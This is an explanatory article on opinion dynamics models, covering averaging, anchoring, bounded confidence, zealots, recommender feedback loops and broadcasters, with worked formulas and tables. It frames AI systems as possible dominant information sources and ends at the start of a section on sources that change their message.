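# Opinion dynamics models with algorithmic curation and dominant information sources

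## What is an opinion dynamics model, and how does a powerful source enter it?

An opinion dynamics model is a set of rules for how each person's opinion changes in response to other people and outside sources. Researchers in social psychology, statistics, physics and computer science build such models to find out when a group comes to agree and when it stays divided. Each simulated person is called an agent, and a network records who influences whom. A computer or a mathematician then applies the rules repeatedly until the opinions settle.

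The earliest models included only people. Later ones add a source, which is anything that sends messages to many agents, such as a broadcaster, a platform or an AI system. A dominant source reaches most of the population and outweighs its rivals. AI has brought new interest to dominant sources. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. They also argue that people may come to experience culture mostly through AI intermediaries that select and interpret it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state.

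### The basic rules

An opinion in these models is either a category, such as for or against a reform, or a number on a scale, such as 0 to 100 for strength of support. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, classify the whole field's models by this choice. The choice matters because two people who disagree can settle on an opinion between their own only if opinions are numbers.

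The oldest rule for numbers is averaging. The psychologist John French published a version in 1956 and the statistician Morris DeGroot a more general one in 1974, and the rule usually carries DeGroot's name. Agent $i$'s next opinion is a weighted average of current opinions:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t), \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Agent $i$'s opinion moves towards the opinions of the agents they listen to. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of attention that $i$ gives to agent $j$, and $w_{ii}$ is the share that $i$ gives to their own current opinion.

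*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) recounts that French wanted a measure of social power. In one of the tutorial's examples, three people stand in a line, and each repeatedly averages their own opinion with those of their immediate neighbours. They eventually agree on the sum of 3/7 of the middle person's starting opinion and 2/7 of each end person's. These fractions are the three people's social power. If the middle person starts at 70 and the others at 0, everyone ends at 30, but if an end person starts at 70 and the others at 0, everyone ends at 20. The long-run source weight, the share of the final average opinion that a source sets, is the same quantity calculated for a source.

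Consensus is hard to avoid under DeGroot's rule. If everyone keeps some weight on their own current view, it requires only one agent who influences all the others, directly or through a chain. The psychologist Robert Abelson was already bothered by this in 1964 and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community from models of this kind. Hegselmann and Krause (2002) quote his complaint in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* and present the main replies in a common notation.

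One reply is anchoring, the pull that a person's own original view keeps exerting on their current opinion. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added it to DeGroot's rule in 1990:

$$x_i(t+1) = a_i\,x_i(0) + (1-a_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

This is DeGroot averaging when $a_i = 0$. An agent with $a_i = 1$ is stubborn, meaning it influences others but never changes its own opinion. Many papers write the same rule using susceptibility, $1-a_i$. Hegselmann and Krause repeat a four-person example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The person at 75 is stubborn, and the other three have anchoring between 0.2 and 0.3. They finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without anchoring in those three, all four finish at 75, the stubborn person's opinion.

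Bounded confidence is a different reply. It assumes that people respond only to opinions within a set distance of their own, the confidence bound $\varepsilon$. People further apart than that "do not even bother to discuss", in the words of Weisbuch, Deffuant and Amblard (2001), in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*. In their version, the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, agents meet in random pairs. If $|x_i - x_j| < \varepsilon$, each moves part of the way towards the other:

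$$x_i \to x_i + \mu\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad x_j \to x_j + \mu\,(x_i - x_j)$$

The usual range for $\mu$ runs up to 1/2, at which the pair meet exactly halfway. The Hegselmann-Krause rule has everyone update at once. Each agent adopts the plain average of all opinions within $\varepsilon$ of their own, their own included:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad N_i(t) = \{\,j : |x_i(t)-x_j(t)| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

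When opinions are categories, the simplest rule is the voter model, in which a randomly chosen agent repeatedly copies a randomly chosen neighbour, with a new random choice of both each time. Agents do not compromise or remember their earlier opinions. In a finite, connected population, chance eventually brings everyone to the same opinion. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, the probability that an opinion takes over equals the share of agents who held it at the start. The wider family of models includes the Ising models that physicists borrowed from the study of magnetism, threshold models of behaviour that people adopt only after several others have, and Robert Axelrod's model of cultural traits.

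### Names for the outcomes

Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, classify outcomes by the number of large opinion groups. One group is consensus, two is polarization, and three or more is fragmentation. A group counts as large if it holds at least a tenth of the population, a cutoff they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Their simulations of the plain Deffuant-Weisbuch rule all start with 10,000 agents whose opinions are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A confidence bound of 0.7 gives consensus, 0.4 gives polarization, and 0.22 gives fragmentation.

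Papers use the word "polarization" differently, which makes them harder to compare. Shirzadi and colleagues use it for any lasting lack of consensus, and Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) warn in *Statistical physics of social dynamics* that authors have used it in opposite senses.

Preference capture is a state in which people's settled views follow what a source favours rather than what they would otherwise have held. An observer can identify consensus or polarization from a single survey, because both describe how opinions are distributed. Detecting capture requires comparing people's opinions with what they would have thought without the source, because capture concerns where the opinions came from. A group can reach consensus without anyone being captured, as the three people in a line do.

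A person's starting opinion can also have no effect on where they end up, even when the group never reaches agreement. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the example of one ordinary person who repeatedly averages their own opinion with those of two stubborn agents who disagree, giving each of the three opinions equal weight. That person ends midway between the two stubborn agents, wherever they began.

### Curators and broadcasters

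A powerful source can enter these equations in two places. The first is the weights, which a curator changes. In Hegselmann and Krause's general model, each $w_{ij}$ may depend on time and on the opinions themselves, and bounded confidence is a special case in which people do their own filtering. A recommender system filters for them by raising the weight of some voices in a person's feed and setting most of the others to zero, usually based on that person's past behaviour. The company that runs it need not hold any view on the subject under discussion.

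A broadcaster sends everyone the same message. In the equations, this is an extra term that pulls all agents towards a fixed position. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe an early model of this kind, in which Taylor linked agents to outside "communication sources". They point out that such a source is mathematically equivalent to one more stubborn agent.

Under DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen averaging, opinions stay within the range of the starting opinions, however the weights change. A curator who only reshuffles what people already say can therefore move the population only within that range, while a broadcaster can pull everyone outside it. In practice the two roles overlap, since a platform that shows all its users the same few accounts turns those accounts into broadcasters. AI writing tools add another way to influence opinion, because they can change a message between writer and reader.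 *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis et al., 2026) models this with a function $f$ such that when person $j$ holds opinion $x_j$, others perceive $f(x_j)$.

### A source that never moves

Suppose everyone follows DeGroot's rule but gives a share $b$ of their attention to a stubborn source at position $s$:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-b)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + b\,s$$

Subtract $s$ from both sides and the source term disappears:

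$$x_i(t+1) - s = (1-b)\sum_j w_{ij}\,\bigl(x_j(t) - s\bigr)$$

If all agents give each other equal weight, the average gap to the source shrinks by the factor $(1-b)$ at every step. In an uneven network the largest gap shrinks at least that fast. A source with 1 percent of everyone's attention halves the gap in 69 steps, because $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$, and closes 99 percent of it in 459. A source with 10 percent needs 7 steps to halve it. The share $b$ thus affects only the speed. Any positive share, however small, takes the whole population to $s$ in the end. (The model does not fix how long a step lasts, so 69 steps could mean 69 days or 69 elections.)

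Here everyone hears the source directly, whereas in a voter model only its neighbours do. A stubborn agent in a voter model is called a zealot. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia (2003) placed one zealot in an infinite grid of agents who copy their neighbours. On a line or a two-dimensional grid, everyone ends up with the zealot's opinion. The remaining gap falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ on a line, but only as $1/\ln t$ on the two-dimensional grid, where halving the gap requires squaring the elapsed time.

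In three or more dimensions, the zealot no longer wins everyone over. Its influence fades with distance, and in one of Mobilia's worked cases an agent only a few sites away leans towards the zealot by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is certainty. This is because an opinion, traced back through the agents it was copied from, follows a random path across the grid. On a line or a flat grid, that path is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three dimensions it may never do so.

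Mobilia's zealot was in fact slightly less than stubborn. Neighbours could convert it, and it kept switching back of its own accord. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the physics literature, notes that early voter-model papers used the word in this looser sense. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, studied zealots who never change, in a population where anyone can copy anyone. With $Z_+$ zealots for one opinion and $Z_-$ for the other, the average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, settles around

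$$\frac{Z_+ - Z_-}{Z_+ + Z_-}$$

In a simulated population of 1,000 with 120 zealots for one opinion and 60 for the other, the formula gives 1/3, which means about two thirds of the population hold the larger camp's opinion at any time. If only one side has zealots, the formula gives 1, which means everyone ends up holding their opinion. The formula does not include the number of ordinary voters or their starting opinions.

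### What anchoring changes

Now give every agent the same anchoring $a$, and let the rest of their attention divide as before, a share $b$ to the source and $1-b$ to other people:

$$x_i(t+1) = a\,x_i(0) + (1-a)\Bigl[(1-b)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + b\,s\Bigr]$$

When opinions stop moving, the left and right sides are equal, and solving for the source's share of the result gives

$$\text{long-run source weight} = \frac{(1-a)\,b}{a + (1-a)\,b}$$

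This holds on any network, provided $a$ and $b$ are the same for everyone. The network determines only whose original views make up the remainder.

| Anchoring $a$ | Source weight, $b = 0.01$ | Source weight, $b = 0.1$ | Source weight, $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

If a public's own views average 20 and a source at 80 gets a tenth of the attention left over from anchoring, the public settles at an average of about 31 when $a = 0.3$ and about 59 when $a = 0.05$. Without anchoring, it settles at 80. The source is the same in all three cases, so capture in this family of models depends on an assumption about the audience. The result also jumps at $a = 0$. A source with 1 percent of attention pulls people with no anchoring all the way to its position, but it pulls people with an anchoring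 of 1 percent only about halfway there from their own views.

Hegselmann and Krause show that a sufficiently connected group reaches consensus only if all members with any anchoring agreed from the start. A stubborn source is such a member, so one anchored member who initially disagrees with it is enough to keep the group from settling entirely on the source's position.

Evidence on how much anchoring real people have is limited, but the Friedkin-Johnsen model is better supported than its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo, who judge it the only such model to have been tested in a sustained series of experiments on people. Castellano and colleagues surveyed the physicists' models in 2007 and found that very little testing against data had been done. The experiments that Proskurnikov and Tempo cite used small and medium-sized groups. They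 are decent evidence that $a$ is above zero when people discuss a question together. But they do not give a value for a whole public exposed to one source for years, and the table suggests that the difference between 0.05 and 0.3 matters a great deal.

The standard rule fixes a person's anchor at the opinion they held when the process began. Proskurnikov and Tempo allow the anchor to differ from that opinion and to come from the media or another outside source. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats an AI model as an outside stubborn agent with a moving anchor that follows the user's own past. If people's anchors move even slowly towards their current opinions, the protection in the table is temporary. The anchor and the opinion can then both settle only at the source's position, and $a$ affects how long they take to get there.

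## What does a recommender do to opinions when it learns from the people it serves?

Unlike the sources described so far, a recommender need not hold a fixed position. It chooses what to show each person based on that person's past behaviour, and its choices influence what the person does next. This is a closed loop, because the recommender learns from behaviour that its own recommendations have changed.

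### One reader and one news feed

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models the loop with a single user of a news aggregator. Her opinion on one issue, $o(t)$, lies between −1 and 1, and she starts from an original view $o_0$. Every article takes a side, so its position $p$ is either +1 or −1. Each round has four steps.

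1. The aggregator compares the share of +1 articles she has clicked on so far with the share of −1 articles. It shows her the more successful side with probability $1-q$ and the other side with probability $q$.
2. She clicks with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,o(t)\,p(t)$. At an opinion of 0.6 she clicks on 80 percent of the +1 articles she sees and 20 percent of the −1 articles.
3. Her opinion moves to a weighted average of her original view, her current opinion and the article's position, with weights that add up to 1:

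$$o(t+1) = \alpha\,o_0 + \beta\,o(t) + \gamma\,p(t)$$

4. The aggregator records whether she clicked, which can change the side it favours in the next round.

Rossi and colleagues deliberately made the headline alone move the user's opinion, whether or not she clicks. Her taste for agreeable news directly affects only her clicks, so any bias in her opinion must have come through the recommender.

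Step 3 is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with anchoring $\alpha$ and a source that gets weight $\gamma$, and the long-run source weight is $\gamma/(\alpha+\gamma)$. What is new is that her clicks decide which side the source takes. In the simulations one side ends up with a lasting majority of the recommendations, and her opinion then fluctuates around

$$o_{\pm} = \frac{\alpha\,o_0 \pm \gamma\,(1-2q)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

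with the plus sign if the +1 side wins and the minus sign if the −1 side does. One of their running examples has $\alpha = \gamma = 0.15$ and a user who leans mildly towards +1, with $o_0 = 0.3$. Their formulas give these long-run values:

| Chance $q$ of showing the less successful side | Opinion if +1 wins | Click rate | Opinion if −1 wins | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
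| 0.25 | 0.40 | 60% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 (random feed) | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

With $q = 0.05$, the same person can end up at twice her original lean or on the opposite side of the issue, depending on chance in her early clicks. People with strong original views cannot switch sides, because both outcomes are possible only if the original opinion $o_0$ lies within $\gamma(1-2q)/\alpha$ of zero, a distance of 0.45 for a user with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

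Most simulated users finish with more extreme opinions than they started with. If the winning side matches the user's own, the formula makes her opinion more extreme whenever it started out milder than $1-2q$, which is 0.9 in the top row of the table. More extreme users also click more, so the aggregator gets more clicks from the people it has moved furthest, although its rule doesn't refer to opinions.

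More randomness in the feed reduces the effect, at a price. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the user's long-run opinion and the one a random feed would have given her. For a user whose own side wins, the gain in click rate over a random feed is

$$\frac12\,\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,o_0\,\Delta + \frac12\,\frac{\alpha+\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Delta^2$$

The trade-off between clicks and distortion depends only on the user, not on the setting $q$. Reducing distortion substantially also gives up much of the gain in clicks. In the example, raising $q$ from 0.05 to 0.25 cuts the distortion by a little under half, from 0.45 to 0.25, but cuts the gain in clicks by nearly two thirds, from 27 percentage points to 10.

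Two simplifications in this model affect its results. The user has no social contacts, and every article is at one end of the opinion scale or the other.

### A platform that plans ahead

Rossi's aggregator looks only backwards, at which side has collected more clicks. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, replace it with a platform that knows how its users' opinions respond to recommendations and plans over an unlimited future. The users influence one another through a network, hold linked opinions on several topics, and stay anchored to their original views. At every moment the platform chooses a stance $u$ to recommend to each user on each topic. It tries to minimise a running cost with these parts:

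- a reward for engagement, counted as a negative cost and measured by the product $x\,u$ of the user's opinion and the recommended stance
- a penalty on polarization, measured by $x^2$
- a penalty on the distance between the user's opinion and the one they would have settled on without any recommender
- a penalty on strong recommendations, measured by $u^2$, to avoid overexposing users
- a penalty on giving neighbours in the network very different recommendations.

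The third item is close to a penalty on preference capture.

The balance between these terms is easiest to see for one user and one topic, when the user would have been neutral without the recommender. Write $w_E$, $w_P$, $w_D$ and $w_X$ for the weights on engagement, polarization, deviation and exposure. The running cost is

$$(w_D + w_P)\,x^2 + w_X\,u^2 - w_E\,x\,u$$

For any opinion $x$, the recommendation with the lowest immediate cost is $u = w_E\,x/(2w_X)$. Putting this back into the formula leaves

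$$\Bigl(w_D + w_P - \frac{w_E^2}{4w_X}\Bigr)\,x^2$$

If the bracket is positive, an extreme opinion costs the platform something even after it has collected all the engagement it can. If the bracket is negative, extreme opinions pay, and more extreme ones pay more. Mariano and Frasca's condition for the whole network is the same comparison, made with the least favourable weights found anywhere among the users and topics:

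$$\min w_D + \min w_P > \frac{(\max w_E)^2}{4\,\min w_X}$$

A design that satisfies this inequality has a best policy, and that policy brings opinions to a stable resting point. The engagement weight is squared, so a company that doubles its reward for engagement must quadruple the penalties on the left side to keep the guarantee. A design that violates the inequality loses the guarantee, but opinions may still settle, because the condition assumes that the worst weights all fall in the same place.

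Mariano and Frasca construct a failure case in which a single user has opinions on two linked topics and the engagement reward exactly cancels the penalties. The platform's best policy is then to keep recommending stances more than twice as extreme as the user's current opinion. The user's opinion follows, the next recommendation is more extreme again, and the opinion grows without limit at no net penalty to the platform. In another case, no best policy exists, because the platform always does better by letting the user's opinion return to neutral more slowly, but loses the entire gain if it holds the opinion still forever.

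Their longer paper, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), includes a case with ten users who all influence one another. The group's average opinion on one topic grows exponentially, while the differences between users stay bounded. A badly designed recommender can therefore drive people to an extreme together without splitting them.

That paper also adds a penalty for recommending stances far from the user's current opinion. Under the cost formula, a platform that shows each user exactly their own opinion incurs no such penalty. With one user and one topic, the platform therefore still benefits from extreme opinions if $w_E$ exceeds $w_D + w_P + w_X$, however heavily it penalises the mismatch.

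Opinions can grow without limit in this model only because the opinion scale is unbounded and the platform can recommend any stance. A real platform can recommend nothing more extreme than the content available, so "unstable" is better read as "pushed as far as the content allows". Mariano and Frasca also assume that the platform sees every user's opinion and knows the whole network, which they list as a limitation. This assumption matters most for the penalty on deviation, because a company can calculate what its users would have thought without its influence only if it can separate that influence from everything else in the data.

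For mitigation, they advise designers to keep the reward for engagement within the limit set by the inequality. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) develops methods for doing so. The best policy may need every user's opinion to choose a single recommendation, so Mariano and Frasca derive policies that use only permitted parts of the network, at some loss of performance. They also describe a network-aware recommender by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which learns from clicks as they arrive and balances engagement against polarization, with guarantees of stability when users follow the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Kühne and colleagues instead adjust how strongly users influence one another, without changing the recommendations.

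These results show what a designer willing to penalise polarization could do. The company chooses the weights, however, and the mathematics includes no incentive for it to penalise polarization.

### Why a large population fails to agree

Any finite population in the plain voter model eventually agrees. De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2022), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, asked how much personalisation it takes to stop this. They give every agent a private source that reflects its past opinions. On its turn, an agent copies a randomly chosen other agent with probability $1-\lambda$ and its private source with probability $\lambda$. Each time the agent takes or keeps an opinion, the odds that its source will show that opinion are multiplied by $c$. If $c = 1.01$, an agent that has taken or kept one opinion 100 more times than the other sees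 it 73 percent of the time. If $c = 100$, an agent that has done so just once more sees it 99 percent of the time.

A little personalisation speeds up agreement in a small population. By chance, most agents' records come to favour the same opinion, and their private sources then act like a single broadcaster. With more personalisation, some simulated populations stay divided, and with a lot, all of them do.

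The outcome depends on a race. Suppose private sources learn fast, so that $c$ is large. After about $1/\lambda^2$ updates per person, the population has separated into two camps with opposite records. Let $m$ be the average opinion at that time, on a scale from −1 to 1. An agent in the minority camp feels a pull of $(1-\lambda)m$ from other people and a pull of $\lambda$ from its own source in the opposite direction. Society wins if

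$$m > \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$ this requires $m$ above 0.25, which means a majority of more than 62.5 percent. At $\lambda = 0.5$ or above, no majority is big enough to win back a camp that has formed.

Population size comes in because the early imbalance is a matter of luck, and luck averages out in large groups. De Marzo and colleagues found in simulations that the imbalance after $t$ updates per person is at most about $t/\sqrt{N}$ in a population of $N$. At the time of separation this is $1/(\lambda^2\sqrt{N})$. Setting it equal to the threshold gives the largest population that can still agree:

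$$N_c = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{\lambda^6} \quad \text{for } \lambda < \tfrac12, \qquad N_c = \frac{1}{\lambda^4} \quad \text{for } \lambda \ge \tfrac12$$

| Share of updates from the private source, $\lambda$ | Largest population that can agree |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 58 million |
| 0.1 | 810,000 |
| 0.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | about 670 |
| 0.5 | 16 |

The chance of agreement falls gradually around these sizes. Slower learning raises the limit, which is about 52 people instead of 16 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 1.01$.

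Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano (2022), in *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, allow any number of opinions, $M$. They simulated 10,000 agents who all began with different opinions. At $\lambda = 0.04$ the agents still agreed in the end, at 0.05 some runs stayed divided, and at 0.08 none reached agreement. When there are few opinions and many agents, the highest value of $\lambda$ that still permits consensus is roughly

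$$\lambda_c \approx 2\,(M^5 N)^{-1/8}$$

This falls to zero as the population grows, and Iannelli and colleagues conclude that even very weak personalisation makes consensus impossible in a large enough system. The conclusion is right, but "large enough" is doing a lot of work. With 20 opinions, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.055 for a million people and 0.023 for a billion. Personalisation at $\lambda = 0.01$ would need some 800 billion people before it prevented agreement. (Their theory fits simulations well when opinions are few and fails to predict how the threshold falls when there are as many opinions as agents.)

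Polarization in these two models is milder than in Rossi's. Several opinions survive, but nobody's opinion becomes more extreme, because opinions are categories. The private source also never introduces an opinion that its owner has not held, except by chance at the start. It works much like anchoring, with the anchor built from a person's record instead of their starting view. It makes people harder for their neighbours to move, and presumably harder for a broadcaster to move for the same reason. The assumption that the record never fades probably exaggerates the effect, since an opinion from a thousand updates ago counts as much as today's. A recommender that gave more weight to recent behaviour would anchor people less firmly.

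### Choosing whom people meet

A platform can also leave the content alone and influence who talks to whom. In 2019 Alina Sîrbu and colleagues built this into bounded confidence, in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*. Their version keeps the compromise of the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule but replaces its random meetings. Agent $i$ meets agent $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ meets } j) = \frac{|x_i - x_j|^{-\kappa}}{\sum_{k \neq i} |x_i - x_k|^{-\kappa}}$$

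where $\kappa$ is the strength of the algorithmic bias, and a minimum distance keeps the formula finite when two people agree exactly. At $\kappa = 0$ meetings are random. At $\kappa = 1$ someone 0.1 away is five times as likely a partner as someone 0.5 away, and at $\kappa = 2$ it is 25 times.

The number of opinion groups rises with the bias. As De Marzo and colleagues summarise the result, populations more often fail to agree and form clusters with distant opinions. This happens even at confidence bounds where random meetings would have produced consensus. The population also takes far longer to settle. Both effects make sense because bounded confidence reaches agreement through people with intermediate opinions, who meet people on either side and draw them together. A biased recommender uses up meetings on pairs who already agree, and by the time more distant pairs meet, nobody may be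 left with an intermediate opinion.

Social media sites also suggest lasting contacts, through features such as "people you may know". In 2021, Fernando Santos, Yphtach Lelkes and Simon Levin modelled these suggestions with an algorithm that connects people who already share many contacts, regardless of their opinions. This produces tightly knit clusters with few links between them. Opinions within each cluster reinforce one another and the population polarizes, even though no links are chosen to avoid disagreement. Santos and his colleagues also considered populations in which some people move towards those they disagree with and others move away. In these populations, links between people with few shared contacts made opinions more moderate.

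This result suggests that hiding political views from the algorithm may not fix polarization, because the network already carries much of the same information.

### Content that everyone sees

All the recommenders so far treat each person separately or match similar people. Real feeds also promote whatever is popular, and *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) adds this to a model of short-video platforms. The model simulates 500 users for 1,000 rounds. Each video takes one of a fixed number of stances, spaced evenly from −1 to 1. In each round, a user watches some part of a video and may like or dislike it. The more of it they watch, the more it shifts their opinion, although every user keeps an anchoring of 0.1. The recommender scores each stance by combining the user's history of likes and watching with the stance's recent popularity among all users.

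Davidson and Ye compared a population that starts mostly near neutral with one that starts in two opposed camps. With 21 stances available, the neutral population became more polarized as the recommender relied more heavily on what had worked before. Near the top of the range they tested, the average squared opinion, their measure of radicalisation, rose by about 69 percent. The divided population became slightly less extreme. They conclude that neutral populations are more susceptible.

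That is true of the change, but the starting points were far apart. The average squared opinion, calculated from the reported spreads, began at about 0.14 in the neutral population and 0.27 in the divided one. The recommender raised the neutral population's average by 69 percent, to about 0.24, which moved it towards division but left it below the divided population's starting value.

The number of stances made an even bigger difference. When the recommender could choose only between −1 and 1, both populations became highly polarized, and likes and viewing time both exceeded 90 percent. Adding a neutral option reversed the result. Most users were closer to 0 than to either end, the neutral content went viral, and opinions gathered around it. Polarization fell with anything from three to nine stances, most of all when one was exactly neutral. With about 11 or more stances, everyone could find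 content close to their own view, and opinions hardly changed.

When popularity counted for about half or more of the recommender's score, one stance usually took over and polarization fell. When it counted for less, personal history dominated and polarization rose, especially in the neutral population.

Viral content moderates opinion in these simulations because it is nearly always neutral, and it is nearly always neutral because both starting populations are centred on zero. In one run the viral content had a stance of 0.1, and users' opinions gathered between 0.1 and 0.2. The mechanism itself does not favour moderation, so a population that began with a lean would presumably gather around that lean, and the minority would move furthest. The results therefore don't show that viral content is generally good for public debate.

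### What makes people divide, and what makes them drift

The models that drive opinions to extremes all assume that engagement depends on the product of the user's opinion and the content's stance. This product determines clicking in Rossi's model, watching in Davidson and Ye's, and the platform's reward in Mariano and Frasca's. If Rossi's click formula also covered moderate articles, a user whose opinion is 0.3 would click on 54.5 percent of articles that match her view exactly and 65 percent of the most extreme articles on her side. The recommender therefore does best by showing her articles more extreme than her own opinion.

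Now suppose that people engage most with whatever is closest to their own opinion. The best recommendation for her is then an article at 0.3, which gives her no reason to move. This may help explain a seemingly contradictory result. Davidson and Ye report that Lanzetti and colleagues extended Rossi's model to a whole population and to articles with any position, and found that the recommender left the distribution of opinions unchanged. A wide choice of content is harmless if people prefer a close match, but it lets the recommender shift opinions further if they prefer stronger versions of what they already think. None of these models can settle which preference real users have, and finding out would take experiments on actual feeds.

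In the voter models and in biased bounded confidence, people can fail to agree even though nobody prefers extreme content. This happens when they hear more of what they already think, or more from those who already agree with them, and the opinions of others have too little weight to bring about agreement.

In Rossi's equations, users divide if their own behaviour determines which side they mostly see, and drift in the same direction if something common to all of them determines it. For a large population with original views spread evenly around zero and the values $\alpha = \gamma = 0.15$ and $q = 0.05$ from before, an aggregator that follows clicks moves about half the users by 0.45 towards +1 and the other half by 0.45 towards −1, compared with a random feed. The population splits, while the average stays near zero. If the company instead fixes the favoured side at +1 for everyone, each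 user still sees 95 percent of one side and 5 percent of the other, but everybody moves by 0.45 towards +1. The average shifts by that amount, and the differences between users are no larger than under a random feed.

The company can choose that common element. In a 2019 model that Davidson and Ye summarise, Perra and Rocha simulated users who read personal timelines of other people's opinions. When the opinions started out equally common, all but one of the methods for personalising the timelines preserved that balance. Inserting a chosen stance into the timelines moved opinions quickly towards it. Popularity ranking can supply the common element without anyone choosing a stance, as it did in the run with the viral content at 0.1.

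A recommender that only follows clicks therefore meets half of the definition of preference capture. Its users end up with different views from those they would otherwise have held, but not views that the platform favours. Their views depend on their original lean and, for people near the middle, on a few chance early clicks.

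## Can one broadcaster bring everyone to its position?

A broadcaster has a position of its own, unlike a recommender that only follows clicks. Under DeGroot's rule, it can bring everyone to that position with any share of their attention, because people keep listening to it however far away it is. Under bounded confidence, people ignore positions too far from their own. If the bound is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a source at 1 has no direct effect on anyone below 0.7. It can reach them only through other people, so its success depends on how its early followers affect everyone else.

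### When a louder source wins fewer people

Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, add a source at position $S$ to the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule. Each step begins with one agent $i$, picked at random:

- With probability $m$, the agent meets the source. If $|x_i - S| < \varepsilon_i$, the agent moves towards it, so that $x_i \to x_i + \mu\,(S - x_i)$. Otherwise nothing changes.
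- With probability $1-m$, the agent meets another agent instead and the usual rule applies, except that each of them has their own confidence bound.

The probability $m$ measures the strength of the source relative to conversation. In the simulations, 1,000 agents start with random opinions between 0 and 1, and the source is at 1. Because $\mu = 0.5$, a successful meeting with the source halves the gap between the agent's opinion and the source's.

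At $m = 1$, people hear only the source. Those who start within their confidence bound of the source end up at its position, 1, and nobody else moves. If everyone's bound is 0.3, the source wins 30 percent of the population. It can win more only if its followers talk to people further from the source while the followers' opinions are still close enough for those people to listen.

Two people are enough to show the trade-off. Suppose both have a confidence bound of 0.4, and one starts at 0.8 and the other at 0.45. Only the nearer person can hear the source. If the two meet before she does, both move to 0.625, which is close enough to the source for both to end up at 1. If she meets the source first, she moves to 0.9. The other person is then 0.45 away from her and never moves again. In each step the pair meet with probability $1-m$, and the nearer person meets the source with probability $m/2$,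 so the chance that they meet in time is

$$\frac{1-m}{1-m/2}$$

This is 95 percent at $m = 0.1$ and 57 percent at $m = 0.6$. The stronger source brings the nearer person to its position sooner and is more likely to lose the farther one.

Pineda and Buendía found the same effect in their large population. They split it into two equal groups with different confidence bounds and counted how often, in 100 random starts, the source won more than half of the population. With bounds of about 0.25 and 0.45, the source did so less often at $m = 0.6$ than at $m = 0.1$. With small bounds, where people approach the source more slowly and have time for conversation, a stronger source won more people. The drop at $m = 0.6$ was larger under the Hegselmann-Krause rule. For some pairs of bounds, the source won a majority in almost every run at $m = 0.1$, but it rarely won one at $m = 0.6$.

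The source also did better when the two groups' bounds were quite different. Closed-minded people who start near the source stay near it and help pull open-minded people toward it. When everyone was equally open-minded, the source usually failed to win a majority unless the bounds were large.

*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) instead varied the size of a stubborn group, placing between 1 and 50 radicals at opinion 0.9 among 50 ordinary agents who followed the Hegselmann-Krause rule. The same equations describe a charismatic leader, a single person whose opinion counts as many times as there are radicals. Hegselmann and Krause later extended this interpretation to other constant signals.

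For some confidence bounds, each increase in the number of radicals slightly reduces the number of people who end up at 0.9. For other bounds, a few radicals convert nobody, a somewhat larger group converts all 50 people, and a still larger group converts fewer than 50. Glass and Glass (2020) report in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* that a group of intermediate size and position often also does best against a rival group.

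Radicals may also make people less open-minded. Hegselmann modelled this by having agents average their confidence bounds as well as their opinions, with the radicals' bound fixed at zero. Fewer people then became radical, because those whose bounds had shrunk stopped listening to the radicals too. He ran each combination only once, from evenly spaced opinions, so the exact ranges may not carry over to other starting opinions. The basic finding that more pressure can win over fewer people is better supported, since Pineda and Buendía obtained it from random starting opinions.

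### A source that moves its message

All these sources repeat one message forever. A source that can change its message does much better.

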